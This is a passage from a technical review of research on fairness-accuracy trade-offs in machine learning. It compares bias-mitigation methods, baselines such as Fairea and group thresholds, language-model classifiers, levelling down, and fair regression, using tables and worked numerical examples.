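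These methods lowered accuracy more often than they lowered any of the disparity measures, which is a poor record for tools meant to reduce disparity. But the table shows only how often changes were significant, and with 50 runs on each side, even quite small differences can be significant. Chen and colleagues also sorted the drops in performance by size and found that, on average over the 11 measures, 42% of combinations had a significant drop that was large relative to the spread between runs. Even such a drop can be small in percentage points, because accuracy may vary little from split to split.

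They also report that performance and fairness both got worse in 25% of cases. Unlike the 53% and 46%, this figure counts single runs and leaves out the error rate difference, so combining them would not show how often only performance or only fairness changed.

The 25% is also not the share of cases in which a method did harm, because Chen and colleagues compared each run with the original model's average over many splits, not with the original model on the same split. Even a method that changed nothing would have below-average accuracy in about half of its runs and above-average disparity in about half. If the two varied independently, about a quarter of the runs would count as worse on both. Real methods do change predictions, so the 25% isn't just chance.

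The differences between methods are more informative. With reweighting, accuracy and disparity both improved in 27% of runs and both got worse in 12%. With one version of calibrated equalized odds, both got worse in 68% of runs, far too many to be explained by chance.

The next table shows how seven of the methods ranked among the 17, averaged over all tasks and classifiers. Lower numbers are better.

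| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Average odds difference | Error rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations | 14 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Equalized odds postprocessing | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Reweighting | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Disparate impact remover | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| Fairway | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Calibrated equalized odds (weighted) | 6 | 14 | 15 | 5 |

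The disparate impact remover makes feature distributions more alike, and Fairway removes ambiguous training records before searching for a model that is both accurate and fair. Learning fair representations reduced disparity in more situations than any other method, but it also harmed performance the most. Reweighting did reasonably well on everything and harmed performance the least overall, with a significant fall in only 27% of the situations tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not change features or labels.

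A method's results also depended on whether the researchers judged it by the measure it was designed for. Reject option classification changes the model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues tuned it for demographic parity and judged it by demographic parity, accuracy and fairness both got worse in only 1.3% of runs. When they judged the same version by the average odds difference, both got worse in 22.6% of runs.

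### Choosing a fixed number of people

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) came to a much more optimistic conclusion. They studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of going to jail within a year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support the 10,000 students in the San Salvador area who were most likely to drop out. The other two tasks were choosing which apartment buildings in San Jose to inspect and, in a hypothetical programme built on public data, which 1,000 school fundraising projects to help.

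In each case, the researchers ranked people, buildings or projects by predicted need and selected from the top. They measured performance by precision, the share of those selected that turned out to have the need. They measured disparity by the ratio between the groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members in need that the programme would reach. To remove the disparity, they gave each group its own cutoff while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the cutoffs on one period and tested them on a later one, as a real programme would have to.

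Before the adjustment, white people in need in Kansas were about 50% more likely to be on the list than others in need, and in El Salvador the disparity was as high as 250%. The adjustment changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four tasks, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In a first experiment with the Kansas data, the average change in precision over all the models tried was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

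A fixed number of places makes a result like this more likely. Write *k* for the number of places, *N* for the number of people in need and *T* for the number in need who get a place. Then

precision = T/k, true positive rate = T/N, number of errors = (k − T) + (N − T).

Only *T* can change. When it rises, precision and the true positive rate both rise and the number of errors falls. Because the number of people selected is fixed, a fairness method can only swap one person for another, and the expected loss from a swap is the difference between their probabilities of being in need.

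Suppose equalising the rates means replacing 50 of the 500 people on a list. If the people removed have a 50% chance of being in need and their replacements have a 45% chance, the programme reaches 2.5 fewer people in need and precision falls by half a percentage point. The loss is small because many people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. If the replacements had only a 20% chance, precision would fall by three points, so a fixed number of places does not guarantee a small loss.

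Whether fairness reduces accuracy also depends on the disparity measure. If 1,500 people need help and there are 500 places, a perfect model could fill every place with someone in need and still give each group the same true positive rate, so this kind of fairness would not reduce accuracy. In an ordinary classification task, however, demographic parity makes even a perfect model less accurate when base rates differ between groups.

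Rodolfa and colleagues found the same pattern with different numbers of places and different group sizes, but the result doesn't apply in every setting. All four programmes offer help, so the main concern is missing people who need it. In a bail decision, wrongly flagging someone matters more, and the court doesn't have to detain a fixed number of defendants. The method also requires knowing each person's group and using it in the decision. And a non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference when there are only a few time periods to compare, as in El Salvador. The small size of the estimated changes is more convincing evidence. As the researchers say, the four programmes are good counterexamples to the idea that fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy.

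### Language models and conventional methods

Some researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for the same prediction tasks. They turn each record into a sentence or two and ask the model for a prediction. The prompt usually includes a few records with known outcomes. Fairness methods for language models mostly work by changing how these examples are chosen, for instance by including equal numbers of men and women.

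In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight such methods with eight conventional ones. They used six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, with three splits for each. Their main language model was GPT-4o-mini, and the prompts contained 16 examples. The table gives accuracy followed by the demographic parity difference for five of the tasks.

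| Task | Conventional, unconstrained | Conventional, mean of 8 fairness methods | Language model, no examples | Language model, mean of 8 fairness methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.849 / 0.181 | 0.834 / 0.108 | 0.768 / 0.262 | 0.785 / 0.154 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.646 / 0.284 | 0.644 / 0.127 | 0.642 / 0.236 | 0.614 / 0.131 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.646 / 0.287 | 0.640 / 0.116 | 0.643 / 0.608 | 0.590 / 0.389 |
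| Credit card, sex | 0.813 / 0.021 | 0.810 / 0.012 | 0.779 / 0.087 | 0.669 / 0.037 |
| Credit card, age | 0.813 / 0.053 | 0.808 / 0.035 | 0.779 / 0.018 | 0.675 / 0.068 |

On average, the conventional methods cut the disparity by between a third and three fifths while losing only 0.2 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Averaged over its eight fairness methods, the language model was less accurate and had a larger disparity than the conventional average in every row. Compared with giving the language model no examples, its eight methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Adult, lowered both accuracy and disparity in three of the other tasks, and worsened both accuracy and fairness on the credit card data with age as the sensitive attribute.

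The averages slightly understate how well the language model can do, because they include crude methods such as deliberately mislabeling some examples. On Adult, the best way of choosing examples reached an accuracy of 0.817 with a demographic parity difference of 0.088, which is close to the average for the conventional methods. Li and colleagues also tried four stronger models on Adult, including GPT-5, and the conventional methods still did better. Those models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't establish how current ones would do.

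Earlier papers had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues traced part of the difference to those papers' use of artificially balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced to randomly drawn test sets of 512 Adult records, the average demographic parity difference more than doubled, as expected, because balancing removes the gap in base rates between groups.

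Language models did much better when the researchers trained them on the whole training set instead of showing them 16 examples. With full training and no fairness method, GPT-4o-mini reached an accuracy of 0.871 on Adult and 0.675 on COMPAS, higher than the conventional models. But its demographic parity difference by race on COMPAS was 0.432, compared with 0.287 for the conventional models. A preprocessing method that weakens the statistical link between race and outcome reduced this difference to 0.117 and hardly changed the F1 score, which went from 0.670 to 0.664. So preprocessing worked on a language model much as it does on a logistic regression. The researchers used a single split of the data for this part of the study and repeated only the predictions, so the results don't show how much the scores would change with another split.

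### Why the conclusions differ

How much accuracy a method loses depends a good deal on which disparity measure it tries to improve. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, compared 18 variants of fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. On Adult, an ordinary logistic regression had a very poor disparate impact ratio but fairly similar error rates for men and women, and methods that aimed at demographic parity lost much more accuracy than most methods that aimed at equalized odds. On the other two datasets, the logistic regression's scores on these measures were closer together, and the two kinds of methods lost more similar amounts of accuracy.

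Islam and colleagues conclude that a method loses more accuracy when the original model does badly on the measure the method targets. This makes sense, because closing a larger gap requires changing more decisions. The results therefore depend partly on the dataset. On German Credit, the original model already had little disparity by sex, so a method could look nearly perfect without doing much.

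They also found that every method improved the measure it was designed for. Chen and colleagues report modest success rates, but they judged every method by all four measures. In Li and colleagues' results on Adult, adversarial debiasing cut the demographic parity difference between men and women from 0.181 to 0.048 but raised the equal opportunity difference from 0.096 to 0.218, so whether it counts as a success depends on the measure used.

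The choice of performance measure can also reverse the result. In the same experiment, reject option classification lowered accuracy on Adult from 0.849 to 0.776 but raised balanced accuracy from 0.768 to 0.781. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so a model can be accurate while missing many of them. A method that predicts "high income" more often will find more of them but make more mistakes overall. Simson and colleagues used balanced accuracy and F1, whereas Islam and colleagues draw most of their conclusions about the trade-off from accuracy, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

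A model that performs poorly at first has room to improve in both accuracy and fairness. Adding the chosen examples improved both for GPT-4o-mini on the Adult dataset. GPT-5 had a much higher accuracy without examples, at 0.833. Adding them lowered its demographic parity difference from 0.262 to 0.207, but its average accuracy fell to 0.750.

The measured trade-off also depends on how strongly a method acts. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, FairMask left accuracy on Adult unchanged at 0.849 and reduced the demographic parity difference only from 0.181 to 0.176. Reject option classification reduced it to 0.036 but lost seven percentage points of accuracy. Someone who tested only one of these methods might report no trade-off or a severe one, depending on which they chose. Simson and colleagues ran each method once per scenario and seed, so their results don't show what a weaker or stronger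 setting would have done.

Some studies report how often accuracy fell, and others report how far it fell. Chen and colleagues found a significant fall in two thirds of their combinations, while Rodolfa and colleagues found changes of less than a point and called them negligible. Both can be right, because a fall of half a point may be statistically significant over 50 splits and still be too small to matter to a programme with 500 places.

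## Which baseline a fairness gain is measured against

A lender that approves everybody, or refuses everybody, has no disparity in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. A fall in disparity therefore means little unless one knows how much accuracy a cruder method would have lost to achieve the same fall. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey, points out that swapping the predictions of randomly chosen people can satisfy a fairness measure.

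Some published methods come close to giving everyone the same prediction. *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) compares a neural network trained on the Adult dataset with seven fairness methods at their default settings. The table shows four of the seven.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Share predicted to have a high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.260 | 24.7% |
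| Learning fair representations | 0.766 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.820 | 0.090 | 16.1% |
| Reject option classification | 0.728 | 0.055 | 39.3% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.793 | 0.005 | 16.7% |

In the data, 23.9% of people have a high income. Learning fair representations removed nearly all of the disparity, but it predicted a high income for only one person in 200. Predicting a low income for everybody would have been about half a percentage point less accurate. Within each sex, the method's scores were little better than chance at telling high earners from low earners. The same method had the best average rank for demographic parity difference in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, so a good rank on disparity alone doesn't show that a classifier is useful.

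### Replacing predictions at random

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, built a baseline out of this problem. They take the original model's predictions, pick some at random and replace them with the majority class, the more common outcome in the data. Suppose the original model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a disparity of 0.20, and 70% of people have the majority outcome. Replacing a share *m* of the predictions gives, on average,

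accuracy = 0.80 × (1 − m) + 0.70 × m, disparity = 0.20 × (1 − m).

The disparity shrinks in proportion to the share of predictions replaced, because everyone whose prediction is replaced gets the same new one, whatever their group. Replacing 40% of predictions at random gives an accuracy of 0.76 and a disparity of 0.12. At the same disparity, a fairness method with an accuracy of 0.77 beats this baseline by one percentage point, and one with an accuracy of 0.75 falls one point short of it.

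Replacing predictions with the minority class or with random labels would shrink the disparity just as fast as replacing them with the majority class, but would lose more accuracy. Hort's *Fairea* code repository includes results for all three versions.

Joining the results for replacement shares from 10% to 100% gives a line that helps sort fairness methods into five regions. The examples below use the same original model.

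| Region | Accuracy | Disparity | Example (accuracy / disparity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Lower | 0.81 / 0.12 |
| Good trade-off | Lower, but above the baseline | Lower | 0.77 / 0.12 |
| Poor trade-off | Lower, and below the baseline | Lower | 0.75 / 0.12 |
| Inverted trade-off | Higher | Higher | 0.81 / 0.25 |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Higher | 0.79 / 0.25 |

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found that 34% of cases were lose-lose and another 15% were poor trade-offs. In about half of cases, the method did worse than the original model or worse than random replacement.

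Chen and colleagues sorted the runs of their 17 methods in the same way. Reweighting did best, with 77% of its runs in the win-win or good regions, compared with 13% for the weighted version of calibrated equalized odds. The results also depended on the classifier and the sensitive attribute. Good trade-offs made up 39% of runs with logistic regression and 27% with random forests. On Adult, poor trade-offs were nearly twice as common for sex (15%) as for race (8%).

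Fairea measures how much a method in the good region beats the baseline by the area between the method's result and the baseline. In the example, the baseline has an accuracy of 0.77 at a disparity of 0.14, so the area is a triangle with sides of one point of accuracy and two points of disparity. When Chen and colleagues averaged the 50 runs and ranked the methods by this area, Fairway was best or tied for best in 30% of comparisons and reweighting in only 13%, although reweighting usually beat random replacement.

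The closer the original model's accuracy is to that of a constant prediction, the harder the baseline is to beat. The German Credit classifier in the first section had an accuracy of 0.697, the same as approving everybody. Its baseline is flat because replacing its predictions with "good" removes the disparity and, on average, loses no accuracy. Any method that loses accuracy then counts as a poor trade-off, even if it removes the disparity entirely.

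This may also help explain why Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on the Portuguese bank data, where 87% of clients have the same outcome. They attribute the result to the difficulty of classifying unbalanced data. But a constant prediction is also hard to beat on such data when accuracy is the performance measure.

When the original model is much better than a constant prediction, the baseline is easy to beat. In the three-tier lending example, the most accurate rule has an accuracy of 0.75 and a demographic parity difference of 0.333, while refusing everybody has an accuracy of 0.517. Random replacement therefore loses seven points of accuracy for every ten points of disparity it removes, while the best possible rule loses one. A method could lose almost seven times as much accuracy as necessary and still count as a good trade-off. Even learning fair representations on Adult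 would narrowly count as one, assuming the test records had the same share of high earners as the full dataset.

The baseline also doesn't work for every disparity measure. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so predicting a low income for everybody gives error rates that differ by 20 points instead of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore left the gap in error rates out of their Fairea results.

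### Separate thresholds on the most accurate model

A more demanding test is to take the most accurate model available, give each group its own threshold, and see whether any other method does better. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two errors in earlier comparisons made such thresholds look worse than they are.

Both errors would affect a comparison of adversarial debiasing and separate thresholds in the Adult table above. Adversarial debiasing was more accurate, at 0.820 against 0.793, but it was also more accurate than the unconstrained network to which the thresholds were applied. Its scores ranked people better within each sex, so part of its advantage comes from a better underlying model. It also left a disparity of 0.090, whereas the thresholds left 0.005. The figures don't show which approach would be more accurate with the same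 scores and the same remaining disparity.

Cruz and Hardt correct for the difference in models with a step they call unprocessing. They take the scores from a model trained with a fairness method and choose a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring disparity. This shows how accurate the model could be without its fairness constraint, so it can be compared directly with ordinary models.

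The other error is to compare methods that enforce fairness to different degrees. Researchers usually made postprocessing equalise error rates exactly, while the competing methods left some disparity. Cruz and Hardt instead allow an equalized odds difference of up to *r* and look for the most accurate decisions within that limit. Setting *r* = 0 requires exact equality, and removing the limit gives unprocessing.

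The calculation uses each group's ROC curve to find which pairs of true and false positive rates the group's scores can achieve, if necessary by randomising some decisions. It then selects one pair for each group to minimise expected errors, with no two groups differing by more than *r* in either rate. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and a computer can usually solve it in seconds.

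Removing the last few points of disparity can cause much of the accuracy loss. In the three-tier example, reducing the equalized odds difference from 0.299 to 0.05 lowers accuracy from 0.750 to 0.726, and removing the rest lowers it to 0.7125. A new method with an accuracy of 0.72 and a disparity of 0.05 would be worse than thresholds chosen for the same disparity, which reach 0.726, even though it would seem to beat exact postprocessing at 0.7125.

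For their main experiment, Cruz and Hardt used five datasets from a US census survey, with race as the sensitive attribute. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. On each dataset, they

1. trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (or none) with 50 random settings each;
2. unprocessed all 1,000 on separate validation records and picked the most accurate;
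3. chose group thresholds for that one model at many values of *r*, again on the validation records;
4. compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test records.

They repeated this with only the two largest racial groups, and again on a version of MEPS, for a total of 11 tasks and 11,000 models. In every task, the single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the margin of error.

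Two of the 11 tasks were weak tests, because the most accurate model already had a disparity below 0.01. Fairness methods may still be useful during training, since on three of the five census datasets the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may benefit from more computing power, and one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

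The earlier argument for separate thresholds assumed that the lender knows the true probabilities. Goethals and colleagues prove that the scores only need to rank people correctly within each group, so a method that changes this order can do better than separate thresholds only if the original order was wrong. Yet all four preprocessing and in-processing methods they tested changed the order. On Adult, the order produced by learning fair representations was almost unrelated to the original order within either sex.

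### Whether the result holds for small datasets

The datasets in Cruz and Hardt's study had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Results were least certain on the smallest, MEPS, even though it had about 10,000 validation records for choosing thresholds. They note that models trained on smaller datasets may estimate the true probabilities less well, so thresholds might no longer be the best option. They left out German Credit because it is small and old and its coding of sex is unreliable, and COMPAS because of problems with how its data were collected.

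Dividing German Credit in the same proportions would leave 200 records for choosing thresholds. About 62 would be coded as women, with about 40 good borrowers and 22 bad. Changing the decision for one of these bad borrowers would move the women's false positive rate by 4.5 percentage points, so aiming for a gap of one point would make little sense. Ricci would have only about 24 validation records across all groups. Setting aside more records leaves fewer for training, while reusing the training records can give misleading error rates because of overfitting, as *OxonFair* (2024) notes.

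Other fairness methods also have to learn from few records, so a small dataset doesn't necessarily favour them. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data generated with added randomness to protect privacy. Postprocessing remained reliable, while preprocessing and in-processing were more fragile. This suggests that thresholds can cope with imperfect training data, though distorted data may not affect the methods in the same way as a shortage of records.

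*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. It compares a simple threshold rule with MirrorFair, a recent method that combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy. The datasets had 1,000 to 45,222 records. The threshold rule used a held-out fifth of the training records to choose a threshold for the disadvantaged group that would give it the same selection rate (the share given the positive prediction) as the advantaged group. The rule was significantly less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks and never significantly more accurate.

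But the rule also had a smaller demographic parity difference than MirrorFair in 19 tasks and a larger one in only four. The comparison is therefore between methods at different levels of fairness, one of the errors Cruz and Hardt describe. The rule was also limited to moving one group's threshold, even where moving the other's would have lost less accuracy. It is an open question whether well-chosen thresholds would still match every other method with only 1,000 records.

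### When the law rules out separate thresholds

Separate thresholds may be unlawful because they use each person's group in the decision. In the United States, for example, lenders may not consider an applicant's race or sex when deciding whether to grant credit. Reweighting avoids this problem because it uses the sensitive attribute only during training.

Some postprocessing methods also need no group labels when making decisions. *CAFP* (2026) describes one that instead queries the model twice for each person and averages the predictions.

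If the law forbids separate thresholds, they can still show how much accuracy is attainable when the attribute is available. But a method that doesn't use the attribute may fall short of them because it has less information, even if it is well designed. A better benchmark for it would be the best rule that doesn't use the attribute, which Menon and Williamson derived in the work discussed earlier.

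### Which group's outcomes changed

Even if a method beats both baselines, the disparity and overall accuracy don't show who gained and who lost. A gap can close because the disadvantaged group does better, the advantaged group does worse, or both. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down for making a better-off group worse off just to reduce a gap.

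One example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers could flag more Black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by flagging fewer white patients. The system would then satisfy equal opportunity, but it would miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

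Fairness measures require equal rates across groups but don't specify how high the rates should be. Maximising accuracy therefore favours whichever changes lose the least accuracy, and these usually include some changes in each group.

In the three-tier lending example, the most accurate way to equalise true positive rates is to refuse about 85% of group A's middle tier. That takes loans away from 28% of group A and gives nobody in group B a new loan. The lender could instead approve about 90% of group B's middle tier, which would lower accuracy by 3.0 points instead of 2.8. The two policies look almost the same on a chart of accuracy and disparity, but they affect borrowers very differently.

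*When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) found that methods with similar accuracy and disparity could have quite different acceptance rates. Reject option classification closed the gap between men's and women's rates by accepting fewer men, while learning fair representations changed the two groups' rates more evenly.

Chen, Li and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on small and medium-sized datasets. They tested eight methods on 32 tasks, made from five datasets and four types of classifier, with 20 splits each. The advantaged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of the 256 combinations of method and task and rose in 7%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The table gives the average change in percentage points for five of the methods.

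| Method | Selection rate, advantaged group | Selection rate, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Equalized odds postprocessing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| FairSMOTE | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| FairMask | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

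FairSMOTE adds synthetic records to balance the groups and outcomes in the training data, and FairMask replaces the sensitive attribute with a value predicted from the other features.

Chen, Li and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, meaning that one group's gains come with losses for the other, but the gains and losses don't cancel exactly. With FairSMOTE, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose more than twice as much as the other group's fell. The groups also differ in size, so equal percentage-point changes can affect different numbers of people.

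The 2025 study contrasts its results with studies of image and language models, in which fairness methods often made the advantaged group worse off without helping the disadvantaged group, or made every group worse off. One explanation is overfitting. Large image models can fit their training records almost perfectly, so a method may equalise error rates on those records without doing so on new ones. In the 2025 study, the models made errors on 9% of their training records, and the groups' selection rates changed in the same directions on the training and test records.

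Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that the methods did not level down, but they use the term only for cases in which the disadvantaged group gains nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use it for cases in which one group gains and the other loses unnecessarily. They found gains for one group and losses for the other when they ran a Fairlearn example on Adult and reweighting on German Credit. The two papers therefore define the term differently but agree on what tends to happen with this kind of data.

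Some of the losses may be avoidable. Chen, Li and colleagues also applied MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group, keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and hardly changed the results for the disadvantaged group. Accuracy was significantly higher in two tasks, lower in two and not significantly different in the rest. But the demographic parity difference was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, so the original version would have looked better in a study that reported only accuracy and disparity.

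The one-sided version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. This increase may be acceptable for a bank that can make more loans, but a programme with a fixed number of places can't select more people.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum true positive rate, instead of a maximum gap between groups. Groups already above the minimum then don't have to do worse. At the least, a study should report each group's rates before and after the method is applied, because the gap alone can't show whether anyone benefited.

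### When the overall selection rate changes

A fairness method can also change how many people it selects, and the resulting drop in accuracy can be mistaken for an effect of making the predictions fairer. On the Adult dataset, reject option classification lowered accuracy from 0.806 to 0.728. It predicted a high income for 39.3% of people, although only 23.9% have one, so at least 15% of its predictions had to be wrong however well it ranked people.

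Applying separate thresholds to the same scores gave a high-income prediction for only 16.7% of people, with an accuracy of 0.793 and a much smaller disparity. Most of the accuracy loss from reject option classification was therefore unnecessary for fairness.

A lower selection rate can also make disparity seem to shrink. If a lender approves 30% of men and 20% of women, and then halves both rates, the demographic parity difference falls from ten percentage points to five. But women remain two thirds as likely as men to get a loan, and fewer people in both groups get one.

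Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend judging the scores separately from the final decisions. They use the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative outcome. On the Adult dataset, it was 0.843 for the original network. Reject option classification and separate thresholds left it unchanged because they change only the decisions. Learning fair representations lowered it to 0.623, so the scores themselves had become much worse.

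Another solution is to compare methods at the same overall selection rate, as Rodolfa and colleagues did in their study of public programmes.

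## Fair regression: measures, costs and results

Regression predicts a number, such as a student's grade or a community's crime rate, and many users prefer this to a yes-or-no answer. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) give job performance, first-year college grades and default risk as examples in *Fair Regression*, and note that practitioners often resist tools that make the final decision for them.

Regression has no positive prediction, so there are no approval rates or true positive rates to compare. Accuracy also needs a different measure, and most studies use mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A lower MSE is better, and an error twice as large counts four times as much.

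### Comparing two sets of numbers

The simplest disparity measure is the gap between groups in mean prediction, but it can miss large differences. Suppose a model predicts grades out of 20. In group A, half the students have a predicted grade of 11 and half have 13. In group B, half have 7 and half have 17. Both means are 12, so the gap is zero. But a school that gives scholarships to students with predicted grades of at least 15 would choose half of group B and nobody in group A.

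The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance detects this. It is the largest gap, across all possible cutoffs, between the shares of the two groups with predictions at or below the cutoff. In the example it is 0.5. It equals the largest demographic parity difference that applying one cutoff to both groups could produce, so if it is zero, every common cutoff satisfies demographic parity.

The KS distance doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are. If every student in A had a predicted grade of 12.0 and every student in B had 12.1, it would take its maximum value of 1. The Wasserstein distance measures the size of the difference by pairing people at the same rank in the two groups and averaging the differences between their predictions. In the scholarship example, it pairs 11 with 7 and 13 with 17, which gives a distance of four grade points. One version (W1) averages the absolute differences.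 Another (W2) takes the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight.

In regression, demographic parity usually means that the groups' predictions have the same distribution, which makes both distances zero. Some researchers require only equal means. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, give the example of job recommendations, where one may want the average recommended salary to be similar across groups but still let the recommendations reflect differences in, say, how much people value flexible hours.

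Unlike these measures, the gap in group error uses the recorded outcomes. It compares the average size of the errors in each group. A small gap doesn't guarantee similar treatment. For example, a model that predicted two points too high for everyone in A and two points too low for everyone in B would have no gap. Agarwal and colleagues also study an upper limit on each group's error, which they call bounded group loss. It is the counterpart of the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed for classification.

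Equalized odds is hard to apply to regression because it compares people with the same outcome, and each exact outcome may occur only once. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) instead compare people with similar outcomes. They pair each person in one group with every person in the other and penalise differences between the two predictions, giving more weight to pairs with closer outcomes. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in their group penalty but not in their individual penalty.

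### The least costly route to parity

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out which predictor has the lowest MSE under demographic parity. Start with the best possible unconstrained predictions, which may use the sensitive attribute. Then, for each person,

1. find the person's rank within their own group;
2. look up the prediction at that rank in every group;
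3. average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

People at the same rank within their groups get the same prediction, so the groups end up with one common distribution. This distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter, has the smallest weighted average of squared W2 distances to the groups' original distributions. Parity increases the MSE by exactly that average. The order of people within each group doesn't change.

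Suppose two groups of equal size have optimal predictions whose distributions have the same shape but means of 10 and 14. Someone in the first group with a prediction of 11 has the same rank within their group as someone in the second group with a prediction of 15, so both get a fair prediction of 13. Every prediction moves by two points, and the MSE rises by 2² = 4. A lender or school that wanted to halve the gap could move every prediction by one point, which would raise the MSE by 1.

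| Gap in means that remains | Distance each prediction moves | Added to MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |

Removing the last point of the gap adds seven times as much error as removing the first. Moving an optimal prediction by a distance *d* adds *d*² to the squared error on average, so small moves add very little. In the three-tier classification example, by contrast, accuracy fell at a constant rate because everyone whose decision changed was equally far from the threshold.

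The curve also depends on how one measures the loss. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses the average absolute distance between the new predictions and the original ones. By this measure, moving every prediction halfway to the barycenter causes half the loss of moving it all the way, and the trade-off is a straight line.

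The measured reduction in disparity also depends on the measure used. Suppose the predictions in the example run only from 9 to 11 in one group and from 13 to 15 in the other. Moving everyone's prediction one point toward the other group halves the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance, but the groups still don't overlap, so the KS distance stays at 1.

For two groups, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, derive a general formula for partial parity. The rise in MSE is

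(share of A) × (share of B) × average over all ranks of (reduction in the gap at that rank)².

With equal groups and a four-point reduction at every rank, this gives 0.25 × 16 = 4, as before. When the gap varies by rank, the best adjustment depends on which distance one wants to limit. Suppose the gap is two points in the lower half of each group and six points in the upper half. To bring the average gap down to two, the best rule narrows the gap by two points at every rank, which leaves gaps of zero and four. To bring the largest gap down to two, the best rule leaves the lower half unchanged and cuts the gap in the upper half to two.

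The formula also gives a minimum for how much full parity increases mean squared error, which anyone can calculate without training a model. Within each group, optimal predictions have the same mean as the outcomes, so the increase is at least the product of the two groups' shares times the squared gap between their mean outcomes. In Chzhen's version of Communities and Crime, the two groups are nearly equal in size and have mean crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the minimum increase is 0.25 × 0.22² ≈ 0.012.

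### Which group bears the error

Overall MSE can rise much less than the MSE for a small group. If the group with a mean of 10 made up 90% of the population, the common mean would be 10.4. Parity would then raise the overall MSE by only 1.44, compared with 4 for groups of equal size, but it would raise the MSE by 0.16 for the majority and 12.96 for the minority.

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a limit that doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. Under demographic parity, the two groups' errors must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions. Suppose these distributions have the same shape but means of 10 and 14, and a model could predict every outcome perfectly. If the groups' shared distribution of predictions centres on 12, both groups are off by two. If it centres on 10, the first group's predictions can be perfect, but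 the second group's are off by four. No algorithm can bring the sum below four. Zhao therefore recommends weighting the groups' errors equally when judging a model, so that a majority can't dominate the result.

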